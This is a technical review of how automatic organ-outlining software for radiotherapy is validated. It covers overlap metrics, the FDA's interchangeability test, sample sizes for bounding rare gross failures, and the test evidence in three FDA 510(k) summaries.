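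Adding a margin loosens the benchmark. *Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation on non-contrast CT* allowed software to agree less well with the experts than they did with each other, by up to 3 ml in volume, 3 mm in HD95 or 20% of the range for scores between 0 and 1. If two experts had a Dice score of 0.70 with each other, software would need only 0.50. The researchers based these margins on how much the experts disagreed, which arguably counts the disagreement twice, since the comparison with experts already allows for it.

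Expert agreement also does not directly measure harm. *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation* points out that scores against an expert's outline measure agreement, not correctness. Experts may share a mistaken habit, and software trained on their outlines will probably learn it. But where the dose barely changes from place to place, experts may disagree by several millimetres without putting the patient at risk.

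### The FDA's interchangeability test

Hu, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA developed a different test because the right answer is uncertain and no threshold has been justified. Their test, described in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, compares the software with a panel of experts without combining the experts' outlines into a reference standard. The FDA released the method as a tool called SegAgree in May 2026, noting that metrics such as Dice lack clinically meaningful cutoffs.

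The test works as follows:

1. Several experts independently outline the organ on each test scan, and so does the software.
2. Testers calculate a Dice score for every pair of outlines. With four experts, each scan has six expert–expert pairs and four software–expert pairs. These scores are the tool's input.
3. For each scan, the tool subtracts the average software–expert score from the average expert–expert score.
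4. It averages these differences over all the scans and calculates a 95% confidence interval.

If δ is the average difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of scans, the interval is approximately

δ ± 1.96 × s / √n

An interval entirely above zero means the software agrees with the experts less than they agree with each other, and one entirely below zero means it agrees with them more. If the interval includes zero, the test has not found a significant difference.

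Hu and colleagues tested whether software was interchangeable with a panel of four radiologists who had outlined 124 lung images. The radiologists' average Dice score with each other was 0.762, and the software's average score with them was 0.690. The difference was 0.072, with an interval from about 0.058 to 0.086, so the software was not interchangeable with the panel. The team had built the software only to illustrate the test method.

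Passing the test is less informative than failing it. Hu and colleagues warn that an interval including zero does not prove that software and experts perform the same. In a small test, the interval may include zero simply because it is wide. If the true difference were 0.03 and the standard deviation 0.08, roughly what the lung results imply, a test with 20 scans would give an interval from about −0.005 to 0.065, and the software would pass. With 124 scans, the interval would run from 0.016 to 0.044, and the same software would fail. A manufacturer would therefore have an incentive to test fewer patients.

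The usual remedy is to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the whole interval to fall below it. If that limit were 0.05, the software in this example would fail with 20 scans and pass with 124. The manufacturer would then benefit from a larger test. However, it would have to justify the limit of 0.05, and the method was partly meant to avoid arguments over cutoffs.

For unreviewed use, a bigger problem is that the test compares averages. In their simulations, Hu and colleagues deliberately treated software as agreeing with the panel if its mean score was the same, even if its scores varied far more. In one setting, the standard deviation was 0.025 for the expert scores and 0.175 for the software scores. The test reported a difference in about 5% of runs, its intended false-alarm rate.

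Software with rare gross failures can therefore pass. Suppose any two experts' outlines always have a Dice score of 0.85. The software scores 0.885 against the experts on 96 scans, because its outlines fall between theirs, and 0 on four scans where it misses the organ. Its mean is 0.8496, almost identical to the experts' 0.85, so SegAgree would show no significant disagreement.

The result can also depend on which experts are chosen, but the interval does not reflect this because the method treats the panel as fixed. A panel that disagrees a lot sets an easier standard. Hu and colleagues advise against choosing experts who produce nearly identical outlines, for example because they all trained at one institution. They consider such close agreement unrealistic.

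SegAgree uses only Dice scores. *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance*, by Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, extends the method to the Hausdorff distance. In their simulations, each metric sometimes detected a disagreement that the other missed, so they suggest using both. The extended test still works on averages, although one very large distance would affect the average more than a Dice score of zero does.

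### Counting the cases that fall short

*Benchmarking robustness of automated CT pancreas segmentation* (Oviedo, Lopez–Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) used expert disagreement differently, by counting how many individual automated outlines reached human performance. The researchers collected 903 CT scans of people without known pancreatic disease and kept 100 for testing. Four people independently outlined the pancreas on each test scan, and comparing their outlines showed how low a person's score could fall.

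The study introduced a metric called the Fractional Threshold (FT):

FT = number of software outlines scoring at least q / total number of software outlines

*From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a review of segmentation metrics, reports that the human cutoff, q, was the first percentile of the human-to-human scores in the original evaluation. Four outlines on each of 100 scans make 600 pairs, so if the team used them all, q would be close to the sixth-lowest score.

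On average, the best software performed about as well as people. Its mean Dice score was 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the human outlines, and its surface Dice was 0.77, compared with 0.75. However, its FT was below the human level in most comparisons, meaning it produced poor outlines more often than people did. People then revised the outlines that the system flagged as uncertain, which raised FT to 0.99. This took an average of 1.54 minutes per case, which Oviedo and colleagues calculate as a 23-fold reduction in workload. Because the 0.99 depended on human review, it is not evidence for using the software alone.

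FT would expose the two missing organs in the 50-patient example, where it would be 0.96 with a cutoff of 0.80. But it does not show how bad the remaining 4% are, and a score of 0.79 counts the same as 0. It also depends on the humans used to set the cutoff. If one of them makes a careless mistake, q may fall and the software's FT may rise. All the test scans were of healthy pancreases, so the results may be worse for patients with tumours, whose anatomy is often less clear.

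### Do good scores match what clinicians accept?

A manufacturer could instead ask clinicians whether each outline is good enough to use. In the conference abstract *Eliminating Physician Dependency Bottlenecks in Automated Segmentation Quality Assurance*, Jockisch, Bramlet and Sedighi report that physicians judged only 52.7% of 402 automatic segmentations clinically accurate. The team had assumed about 90%, based on Dice scores.

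The gap is large, but the abstract does not state the organs, the number of physicians, the criteria for a pass or the Dice threshold behind the 90% figure. The result is reasonable evidence that a high Dice score does not guarantee a usable outline, but weak evidence about how often Dice scores and physicians' verdicts disagree. Jockisch and colleagues also trained a model to predict the physicians' verdicts by comparing outlines from independently developed software. At best, it was right 82% of the time.

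Scores can also understate the quality of an output. *AUGMENT* (McCague, Buddenkotte and colleagues) tested software for outlining ovarian cancer. Its mean Dice scores were modest, at 0.72 in the pelvis and 0.64 in the omentum, a fatty layer in the abdomen. A specialist radiologist rated unlabelled outlines from 27 scans on a scale from 0 to 7, based on errors such as missing regions and inaccurate edges. Her ratings did not differ significantly between the software and trainee radiologists. However, the trainees averaged only 3.22, and one specialist's ratings of 27 scans cannot establish that the software was as good as the trainees.

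Clinicians may disagree about what is acceptable, too. In *MKNet-family architectures for auto-segmentation of the residual pancreas after pancreatic resection*, Böhm, Andel and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiologists to judge 81 outlines of what remained of the pancreas after surgery. The radiologists rated 79% as needing minor changes or none, but their agreement was low (kappa 0.23). All ten chose the same category for just one outline, and for 30 of the 81, at least one radiologist saw no need for changes while another wanted substantial ones.

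Reviewers' expectations about AI can also affect their verdicts. In a separate part of the ovarian cancer study, 20 people rated outlines without being told whether a person or AI had drawn them. They scored both AI and human outlines higher when they thought a person had drawn them. A test based on clinicians' verdicts therefore needs several blinded reviewers and written criteria for a pass. Even then, clinicians looking at an outline may not know how an error will affect the dose.

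### What the FDA asks about bias and precision

The FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022) covers software that turns images into numerical measurements. It applies more directly to an organ's volume than to its outline, but it addresses the same problem of setting error limits.

The guidance distinguishes bias, the systematic difference between a measurement and the true value, from precision, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. If software measures a 10 mm tumour as 7 mm on one scan and 13 mm on another, the average bias is zero, but neither result is much use. If it measures 12 mm every time, it is precise but biased by 20%.

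As in the later draft guidance on AI, the manufacturer sets the limits before testing, according to the intended use. It also has to choose a reference standard, define what counts as one case and plan the statistics. The FDA's example of a possible specification is a bias below 10% for lesions between 3 and 20 mm. Testers could check this using phantoms, which are objects of known size made for scanning. The manufacturer should report uncertainty over the whole range of sizes, because software that measures large lesions well may do worse on small ones.

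A bias limit alone would not be enough when no one reviews each output. Suppose software overestimates organ volume by 2% on average, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8%. It easily meets the 10% limit on bias, but about 22% of its individual measurements are wrong by more than 10%.

The FDA asks for stronger evidence if users cannot correct the output. It reasons that users of semi-automated software can catch gross errors, though they may miss modest ones, and that fully automated software may bypass this check. Manufacturers of fully automated software should therefore test it on patient scans that cover the expected range of use, including difficult cases. Phantoms can help but probably cannot replace patient scans. Manufacturers should also help users understand when the software may make errors that are hard to notice. The FDA's guidance is not binding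 and sets no general limit on gross errors.

### Average, share and outright ban

An acceptance criterion can limit the average error, limit the share of cases outside tolerance, or ban particular gross failures. In the hypothetical 50-patient test, where 48 outputs had Dice scores of 0.92 and two omitted the organ, the software could pass either of the first two kinds of criterion but would fail a ban on missing organs.

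| Type of criterion | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average error | Mean Dice of at least 0.85 | Pass (0.88) |
| Limit on share outside tolerance | No more than 5% of outlines below 0.80 | Pass (4%) |
| Ban on named gross failures | No missing organs | Fail (two missing) |

A limit on the average error helps detect small, consistent errors. Software that draws every organ 1 mm too small may stay within tolerance in each patient while still underestimating the volume that needs protection. A limit on the share of cases outside tolerance protects individual patients better, and regulators already use one for some glucose sensors. But under this limit, every case outside tolerance counts the same, whether the outline is slightly too small or missing entirely.

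A ban on gross failures requires the manufacturer to list those failures in advance, using its risk analysis. For organ outlines, the list might include a missing organ, an outline on the wrong organ, left and right swapped, and missing slices. Compliance with the ban is the hardest of the three kinds of criterion to prove, because finding no gross failures in 50 patients does not show that the true rate is zero. Software intended for unreviewed use probably needs all three kinds, with tolerances set separately for each organ.

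## How many test cases are enough?

When a test finds no gross failures, the highest plausible failure rate depends mainly on the number of cases tested. Software that has no gross failures on fifty scans, more than many published studies test, could still plausibly fail on almost 6% of cases.

### What a clean test proves

Let p be the software's true failure rate. Each test case passes with probability 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Software that fails in 10% of patients would pass 29 out of 29 cases only 4.7% of the time. If the software passes all 29, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that its true failure rate is below 10%.

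The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen exactly 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small studies in which no patient has a particular side effect. For more than about 30 cases the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean cases needed to support a chosen failure rate:

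n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up

If one or two cases fail, the tester adds up the probabilities of seeing each number of failures from zero up to the number observed, and again finds the failure rate at which the total is 5%. The table gives the number of cases needed at 95% confidence. Reliability is the share of cases without a failure.

| Reliability supported | Highest failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
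|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Allowing one failure raises the number of cases required by more than half, and allowing two doubles it. The manufacturer has to choose a column before testing. Suppose it plans 59 cases, sees one failure and continues to 93. It has given itself two chances to pass, and software with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

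If a hospital tests 50 scans and finds no gross failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. At 20,000 scans a year, that could mean over 1,100 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 50 scans are too few to tell. Software that fails in 1% of patients, or 200 a year at this hospital, would pass the same test 61% of the time. If one of the 50 scans had failed, the bound would be 9.1%, or more than 1,800 failures a year.

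Software needs a much larger test to replace good reviewers than to replace mediocre ones. In the earlier hypothetical case, if reviewers caught 70% of gross failures, unreviewed software could have at most 0.6 gross failures per 100 outlines. Supporting that limit requires 498 test cases with no gross failures. If reviewers caught 95%, the limit would drop to 0.1 per 100 and the test would need 2,995 such cases.

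Software also needs a failure rate well below the maximum allowed to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the rate allowed for 99% reliability, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. A test of roughly 1,900 cases that allows up to 12 failures would support the same claim and raise the chance of passing to about 80%. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider this chance, which is called statistical power.

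The confidence level is also a choice. Carter and Woolson describe a treatment meant to prevent the hearing loss that the cancer drug cisplatin causes in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson accept looser standards in pilot studies because a larger trial will normally follow. When AI outputs are used without review, no larger trial follows before patients depend on them, so there is a case for requiring more than 95% confidence. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of error-free cases needed to show 99% reliability from 299 to 459.

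### Twenty organs in one patient

Radiotherapy software usually outlines many organs on each scan. Suppose it outlines 20, and each outline is acceptable 99% of the time, independently of the others. All 20 would be acceptable in about 82% of patients (0.99²⁰), so almost one patient in five would have at least one unacceptable outline.

Real failures are probably not independent, because a metal implant, an unusual position on the couch or a scan that stops too early can spoil several outlines at once. The share of patients with a full set of acceptable outlines would be 99% if failures always occurred together and 80% if no two ever occurred in the same patient. If a manufacturer reports results only organ by organ, the hospital can't tell where in that range the software falls.

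The same clustering means that 20 outlines from one patient are not 20 independent tests. If a study of 50 patients produces 1,000 outlines and none fails, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate for any one organ, because the software has outlined each organ only 50 times, once per patient. Applying the formula to all 1,000 outlines would give a bound of 0.3%, but that would wrongly treat them as independent. Pooling also hides which organs are hard to outline, since hundreds of good lung outlines are little evidence that the software can outline the pancreas.

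Counting patients instead of outlines avoids most of this problem. A patient passes only if all 20 outlines are acceptable, and 299 passes in a row support 99% reliability for the whole set, regardless of how the failures cluster. Reaching the same conclusion from separate organ results, assuming independence, would require showing that each organ fails no more than 0.05% of the time, which takes almost 6,000 patients without a failure. Per-organ results are still useful for finding weak spots.

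### Subgroups and hospitals

Each group of patients that needs its own guarantee also needs its own test cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three can be applied separately to groups such as age and sex. To show 99% reliability on each of five scanner models, a manufacturer needs 299 clean cases per model, or 1,495 in total. Each bound still has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 23%. To be 95% confident in all five together, the manufacturer needs 459 clean cases per model, or 2,295 in total.

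Rare anatomy is even harder to test. If a variant occurs in 1 patient in 500, a test of 299 consecutive patients has a 55% chance of including nobody with it. Finding 299 patients with the variant would take about 150,000 consecutive scans. A manufacturer would more realistically search hospital archives for the variant, or exclude these patients from unreviewed use.

Scans from one hospital also tend to resemble each other, because they share scanners, protocols and local habits. A standard correction estimates how many independent cases a clustered test is worth:

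effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of scans per hospital and ρ measures how strongly results within a hospital go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 100 scans from each of three hospitals and ρ = 0.05, the 300 scans are worth about 50. Ten scans from each of 30 hospitals would be worth about 207. The correction is only approximate for rare failures, but it shows why adding hospitals can be more useful than adding scans.

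Results from different hospitals can diverge widely. In *Touchstone Benchmark*, Bassi, Li and colleagues tested 19 algorithms for outlining nine abdominal structures on 5,903 CT scans. Several algorithms' Dice scores for the same organ differed by 15% or more between test sets, and one algorithm's kidney score differed by over 80%. The main test set had 5,160 scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. On it, one leading algorithm's average pancreas score was 83.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 11, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.3 points, compared with ±3 for 50 scans. But the narrower interval applies to patients like those at Johns Hopkins, scanned on the two scanners that supplied the data.

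### Averages, floors and rare failures

The number of cases needed depends on the test's purpose. A manufacturer may want to estimate an average precisely, show that a rate such as sensitivity exceeds a preset minimum, or put an upper bound on the rate of rare failures. A test large enough for one of these aims may be far too small for another.

For an average, the number depends on how much scores vary between patients. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores and w the desired width of the 95% interval, then

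n ≈ (3.92 × σ / w)²

El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, checked this approximation against bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws cases from the test set to see how much the average changes. The two methods agreed closely, even for HD95, whose values are irregularly distributed. On 110 scans of the hippocampus, a brain region with fairly consistent anatomy, Dice scores had a standard deviation of 2.8 points and the average was accurate to ±0.5. On 334 brain tumour scans, the standard deviation was 11.9 points and the average was accurate only to ±1.3, despite three times as many cases. El Jurdi and colleagues conclude that an interval one Dice point wide requires 100 to 200 cases for easy tasks and can require more than 1,000 for hard ones.

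A larger study, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), covered 12 segmentation tasks and 12 classification tasks, with 19 models for each. Segmentation typically took about 250 cases to get an interval 5 Dice points wide. Classification, where software assigns each image to a category, took about 1,000 cases to get an equally narrow interval for balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each category. A likely reason is that a classification is either right or wrong, while an outline's score combines information from thousands of points. A gross failure is also a yes-or-no result, so the efficiency of measuring Dice scores doesn't carry over to counting failures. Even if none of 250 scans is a gross failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 1.2%.

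Proving that a rate exceeds a floor requires a different calculation. If p₀ is the floor and p₁ the true rate the manufacturer expects, an approximate formula is

n ≈ [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the rate is above the floor, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of passing if the software is as good as expected. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that an automatic check catches more than 80% of gross failures. If the check catches 90%, the test needs about 83 gross failures. If it catches 85%, the test needs about 368, because 85% is harder to distinguish from 80%. Only gross failures count towards these numbers, so if 2% of outlines are gross failures, finding 83 takes about 4,150 outlines. A trial of an autonomous retinal screening device set floors like this in advance for both sensitivity and specificity.

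For rare failures, the manufacturer can use the zero-failure formula only if it can realistically expect none. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients given a painkiller, the number considered feasible within two years. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added comparison groups of similar patients. The same design suits outlines if even experts sometimes fail, because testers can compare the software's failure rate with that of the reviewed process it would replace. For extremely rare failures, testing alone becomes impractical, since showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure.

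### What published guidance recommends

The most developed guidance on test size concerns models that predict a patient's risk, such as the chance of getting worse in hospital. Testing these models on new data is called external validation. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly sampled from a large dataset and concluded that a test needs at least 100 events, meaning cases of the outcome being predicted, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a stricter suggestion of more than 250 patients with the event and more than 250 without it.

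*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) argues that such rules are only a starting point, because the precision of a result also depends on the model and the patients. It recommends calculating the number of patients needed for each measure of performance and using the largest. In its example, a model predicts which patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. Measuring how well the model separates patients who deteriorate from those who do not takes 347 patients. Checking whether the predicted number of deteriorations matches the actual number takes 423. Checking whether predicted risks are too extreme, or not extreme enough, takes 949, so the study needs 949.

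A rule of 100 events would have required only 233 patients. Riley and colleagues simulated studies of 233 and 949 patients, using a model whose predictions were correct. With 949 patients, the observed risk for a given prediction varied by about 5 to 15 percentage points between studies over most of the range of predictions. With 233, it varied by 20 to 25 points, enough to make a good model look bad. Increasing the sample to 2,137 patients reduced the variation only slightly compared with 949.

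These numbers do not transfer directly to outlines, where the events of interest are usually failures. If 1% of outlines fail, observing 100 failures would take 10,000 outlines. The procedure transfers better. A manufacturer can list its claims, choose the precision each one needs, and use the largest sample size that any claim requires. In the examples above, it might need 250 scans for the average Dice score, 299 for overall reliability and 2,295 for separate guarantees on five scanners, so it would test 2,295. According to *powerROC* (2025), TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, now requires researchers to justify the size of a validation study.

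### How large are published test sets?

Most published segmentation tests are much smaller than this. El Jurdi and colleagues surveyed 3D segmentation papers published in three journals in 2022 and found a median test set of 25 cases. *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?* (2022) reports an earlier survey of one of those journals, which found a median of 21 cases and an independent test set in only 66% of experiments. André and colleagues cite a median of 62 for papers at a 2023 conference. Competitions, in which teams submit software for the same task, use somewhat larger test sets. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reports a median of 102 test cases and a maximum of 47,227.

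The table shows the failure rate that each median size would leave open, even if the software never failed.

| Type of test | Median number of cases | 95% upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers, 2022 (El Jurdi and colleagues) | 25 | 11.3% |
| Conference papers, 2023 (André and colleagues) | 62 | 4.7% |
| Competitions (*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*) | 102 | 2.9% |

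Test sets are small partly because it is expensive to have experts outline every organ on every test scan. Bassi and colleagues point out that researchers also tend to use most of their outlined scans for training. Small test sets can be adequate for comparing methods when one is clearly better. These test sets are far too small to support unreviewed use, though manufacturers' own test sets for cleared contouring products may differ from those in research papers.

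### When the numbers can be trusted

All of these calculations assume that the test cases represent the patients on whom the software will be used. El Jurdi and colleagues warn that a confidence interval reflects chance variation in sampling from one population and does not account for a move to a different one. If the test leaves out patients with hip implants, 2,995 scans without an error provide almost no evidence about how the software handles them. The most direct way to guard against such gaps is to test consecutive or randomly selected patients from the hospitals that will use the software.

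The device also has to stay the same. An update may fix one failure and introduce another, so the old bound does not automatically apply to the new version. Even during testing, if the software fails on one of 299 scans and the developers correct the fault, they cannot count a rerun of the same scans as a clean test, because they designed the correction around one of them. They need fresh scans.

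Keeping training and test data separate is hard. Scans of the same patient should not appear in both, and the test set should not influence design decisions. *MS-DKC* (2026) points out that choosing cut-off settings on the test set overstates the software's performance. The temptation to do this is strongest with small datasets, such as a public set of retinal images with only 20 for training and 20 for testing. Cross-validation, which rotates the same cases between training and testing, helps show how stable the results are, but *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises against substituting it for an unseen test set.

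Bassi and colleagues kept the Johns Hopkins scans private because developers can tune their software to a test set once it is public. Their second test set was less independent because its 743 scans came from a public Swiss collection that also supplied 485 other scans for training. In the benchmark's summary, the researchers describe the test scans as coming from 11 additional hospitals, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the Swiss scans do not come from completely unseen hospitals.

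Repeated testing can produce a misleading pass even when the test set is private. Suppose a manufacturer develops five versions, each with a true failure rate of 5%, tests each on 59 new cases and releases any version that passes. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 22% chance that at least one will. A regulator who sees only the successful test would be overconfident, so the manufacturer should report every attempt.

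Finally, testers have to recognise every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before relying on a report of none. The same applies to outlines, because clinicians miss some errors. If testers recognise only 70% of gross failures, 299 apparently clean scans support an upper bound of 1.4% on the failure rate, instead of 1%. A 1% bound would take 427 such scans. Comparing every outline with a reference standard should catch more failures than a quick look, provided the reference standard is correct.

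### Adding difficult cases on purpose

Enrichment means adding rare or difficult cases to a test set so that it contains more of them than it would by chance. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of software for lung cancer screening, used enrichment to reach a planned minimum of 132 patients with cancer. Its original test set had only 66 patients with cancer after exclusions, so the researchers added 66 more, chosen at random from a national screening trial. This made the estimate of sensitivity more precise without adding thousands of healthy patients.

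For outlines, enrichment can give a much tighter bound on the failure rate among the patients most likely to have problems. If 10% of patients have a hip implant, an ordinary test of 300 scans includes about 30 of them, and even if none of those fail, the failure rate in that group could be as high as 9.5%. If the manufacturer makes half of the 300 scans implant cases and none fail, the bound falls to 2%. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* recommends setting the minimum number of rare or critical events before the study, which would prevent a manufacturer from finding out afterwards that it had tested too few.

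However, an enriched test no longer has the same mix of patients as ordinary practice. In the earlier example, the software failed in 1% of patients with ordinary anatomy and 10% of those with implants. A test with equal numbers of each would show a failure rate of 5.5%, while the true rate in the hospital is 1.9%. The manufacturer can correct this by weighting each group's failure rate by its real share of patients, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, but only if it knows those shares.

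Enrichment can also make software look better than it is. In the lung study, doubling the cancers raised their share of the test set from about 3% to 6%. With a hypothetical sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the share of positive results that are cancer would rise from 23% to 37% with no change to the software. Sensitivity and specificity are safer to report, as long as the added cancers are typical. If they are larger or more obvious than those found in screening, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

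How testers choose hard cases also matters. Scans that look difficult to a clinician may be easy for the software, and so may scans on which an older version failed, if the developers have since fixed those failures. It is safer to estimate the overall failure rate from a random sample and separately report results for groups of difficult cases, chosen by written rules before anyone runs the software on them.

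## How are organ segmentations validated, and why are they still checked?

Manufacturers of contouring software mostly test it on stored scans and report its average overlap with outlines that people drew by hand. Regulators accept this evidence for software that assists a clinician, but these tests reveal little about rare failures. Hospitals also keep checking the software's outlines because the terms of sale often require it, local protocols differ, and the software does worst on unusual patients.

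### What manufacturers tested

The FDA publishes a summary, written by the manufacturer, of each successful 510(k) application. The table compares the *510(k) Summary* for Radformation's AutoContour V5 (FDA, 2026), Siemens's AI-Rad Companion Organs RT (FDA, 2026) and Varian's AI Contouring (FDA, 2026). Varian's product uses Siemens algorithms unchanged, so the Siemens and Varian rows are not independent evidence.

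| Product | CT test scans | Who drew the reference outlines | Acceptance criterion | Wording on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoContour V5 | First test: 49 per structure on average, from several countries. Second test: 5 to 62 per structure, from public collections and partner hospitals | Two physicists, one dosimetrist (a treatment-planning specialist) and three radiation therapists | Mean Dice of 0.80 for large structures, 0.65 for medium and 0.50 for small; mean clinician rating of at least 3 out of 5 | Assists planners "in contouring and reviewing structures" |
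| AI-Rad Companion Organs RT | 469, from five continents | Trained annotators, with correction by a radiation oncologist | New organs: better than a baseline set below earlier products' results. Existing organs: mean Dice within 3% of the previous version | Users need other software "to review, edit, and accept contours" |
| AI Contouring | 469, from five continents | People, by hand | Two of three: Dice no worse than an earlier product, surface distance no worse, mean user rating of at least 3 out of 4 | Same as AI-Rad |

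AutoContour's pass marks are lenient. If an outline lies entirely inside the organ and covers a fraction f of it, then

Dice = 2f / (1 + f), so f = Dice / (2 − Dice)

Software could therefore miss a third of every large organ and still average 0.80, the threshold for large organs. It could also meet the thresholds for smaller structures while missing 52% of each medium one, such as the gallbladder, and two-thirds of each small one, such as the retina. Most structures scored far above these thresholds, but the manufacturer had promised only to meet them.

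AutoContour's results for the heart show how a mean can hide failures. In the first test, on 50 scans, the software passed on the heart with a mean Dice score of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.31, according to FDA figures. Scores of 0.93 on most scans and zero on six or seven would produce similar figures. The summary does not list individual scores, so a larger number of partly wrong outlines could also explain the spread. The confidence interval for the mean is 0.81 ± 0.09, so the true mean could well be below the pass mark of 0.80.

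On 20 scans from other sources, the mean score for the heart was 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.04. That is reassuring, but 20 scans without a gross failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%. Other structures had even fewer scans. The first test included four of the right ischium, part of the hip bone, and four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

Five neighbouring vertebrae in the chest had a similar pattern in the second test, with means of 0.81 or 0.82 and standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.34. The software may have numbered the vertebrae wrongly on a few scans, which would explain the pattern because a perfect outline of the wrong bone scores zero. Clinicians still rated these outlines 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 on average, so the ratings did not reveal the problem either.

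Some structures were accepted despite scoring below the pass mark. The FDA summary reports that all CT structures passed the second test, but its table gives the tentorium, a membrane in the brain, a mean of 0.61 against a pass mark of 0.65. For MRI, the summary reports one failure, but the table shows at least two structures below 0.65: part of the bladder at 0.56 and a bowel model at 0.50. The manufacturer defended the acknowledged failure by citing an average clinician rating of 3.90. That argument is reasonable if a clinician will correct the outline, but it would be a poor one for unreviewed use, where the pass mark should decide whether a structure is accepted.

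Siemens mostly set its criteria relative to earlier products. For the cornea on MRI, the FDA summary gives a criterion of 0.40, set 0.10 below the pass mark for AutoContour, another company's product. An outline covering a quarter of the cornea would meet it. For existing organs, Siemens allowed a difference of up to 3% from the previous version. In principle, five updates could each lose almost 3 points and still pass, leaving the software nearly 15 points worse. There is no sign that this has happened, and the heart's score rose from 0.92 to 0.93 in the latest version.

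Requiring two passes out of three can let a weak outline through. In Varian's test, the right coronary artery had a mean Dice score of 0.27, against 0.38 for the earlier product, and the FDA summary lists it as failing the overlap comparison. It passed on surface distance, so a user rating of 3 was enough for Varian to include it. An outline like that may give an oncologist a useful start on a thin, barely visible vessel, but it should be edited before anyone uses it to calculate a dose.

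None of these criteria rules out specific kinds of gross failure. The closest is a limit for an older version of Siemens's software, which was tested on 113 cases. Innolitics' *AI-Rad Companion Organs RT*, a digest of the FDA file, lists a required fail rate below 15% for lymph nodes in the head and neck. That limit is workable when someone checks each outline, but without review it could leave one patient in seven with an uncorrected failed outline.

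The larger test sets look better, but their totals overstate the evidence for particular body regions and age groups. The Siemens summary gives 469 CT cases in one place and 517 in another. Varian's 469 include 113 of the head and neck and 92 of the pelvis, so if no case failed, the upper bounds on the failure rate would be 2.6% and 3.2% for those regions, compared with 0.6% for the whole set. Varian knew the age of only 74 patients, and seven of them were 50 or younger. The FDA summary says younger patients may need "a more careful review", so it relies partly on the reviewer to make up for the gap in the evidence.

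### Does the clearance require someone to look?

The indications for use of the Siemens and Varian products, the part of the clearance that defines what each product is for, require users to review, edit and accept the outlines in other software. The FDA summary also describes an option to send Siemens's outlines straight to the planning system without confirming them in the preview screen. Even with that option on, a person must review the outlines before using them for planning. This restriction is in the product's labelling, and unreviewed use is technically easy.

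Other products have looser wording. AutoContour "assists" planners, and its summary quotes the indications for Limbus Contour, another Radformation product, as helping trained staff "derive optimal contours for input to radiation treatment planning". The quoted wording does not mention review, but this should not be read as permission to skip it, because Radformation did not submit the wording as a claim that unreviewed contours are accurate. A hospital should still read the full instructions, since the short statement of use may not settle whether review is required.

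Siemens ran no clinical tests for its update and the FDA required none, which is consistent with the 510(k) route. None of the three companies had to show what would happen to patients if clinicians stopped checking the segmentations.

### What professional bodies ask for

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England, assessed nine contouring products, including AI-Rad, Limbus Contour and ART-Plan, in *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023). It allowed hospitals to use them while more evidence was collected, with a health professional reviewing the outlines. NICE judged whether the software was worth using with review, so its approval is not evidence for using the software without review.

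The European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) published a joint guideline on AI in radiotherapy in 2024. It contains 19 statements, each graded recommended or highly recommended, and covers segmentation, treatment that changes from day to day, and quality checks after software updates. The guideline does not bind manufacturers or hospitals.

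The Royal College of Radiologists issued statements on auto-contouring in 2025, but professional guidance cannot make software legally responsible for a patient's radiation exposure.

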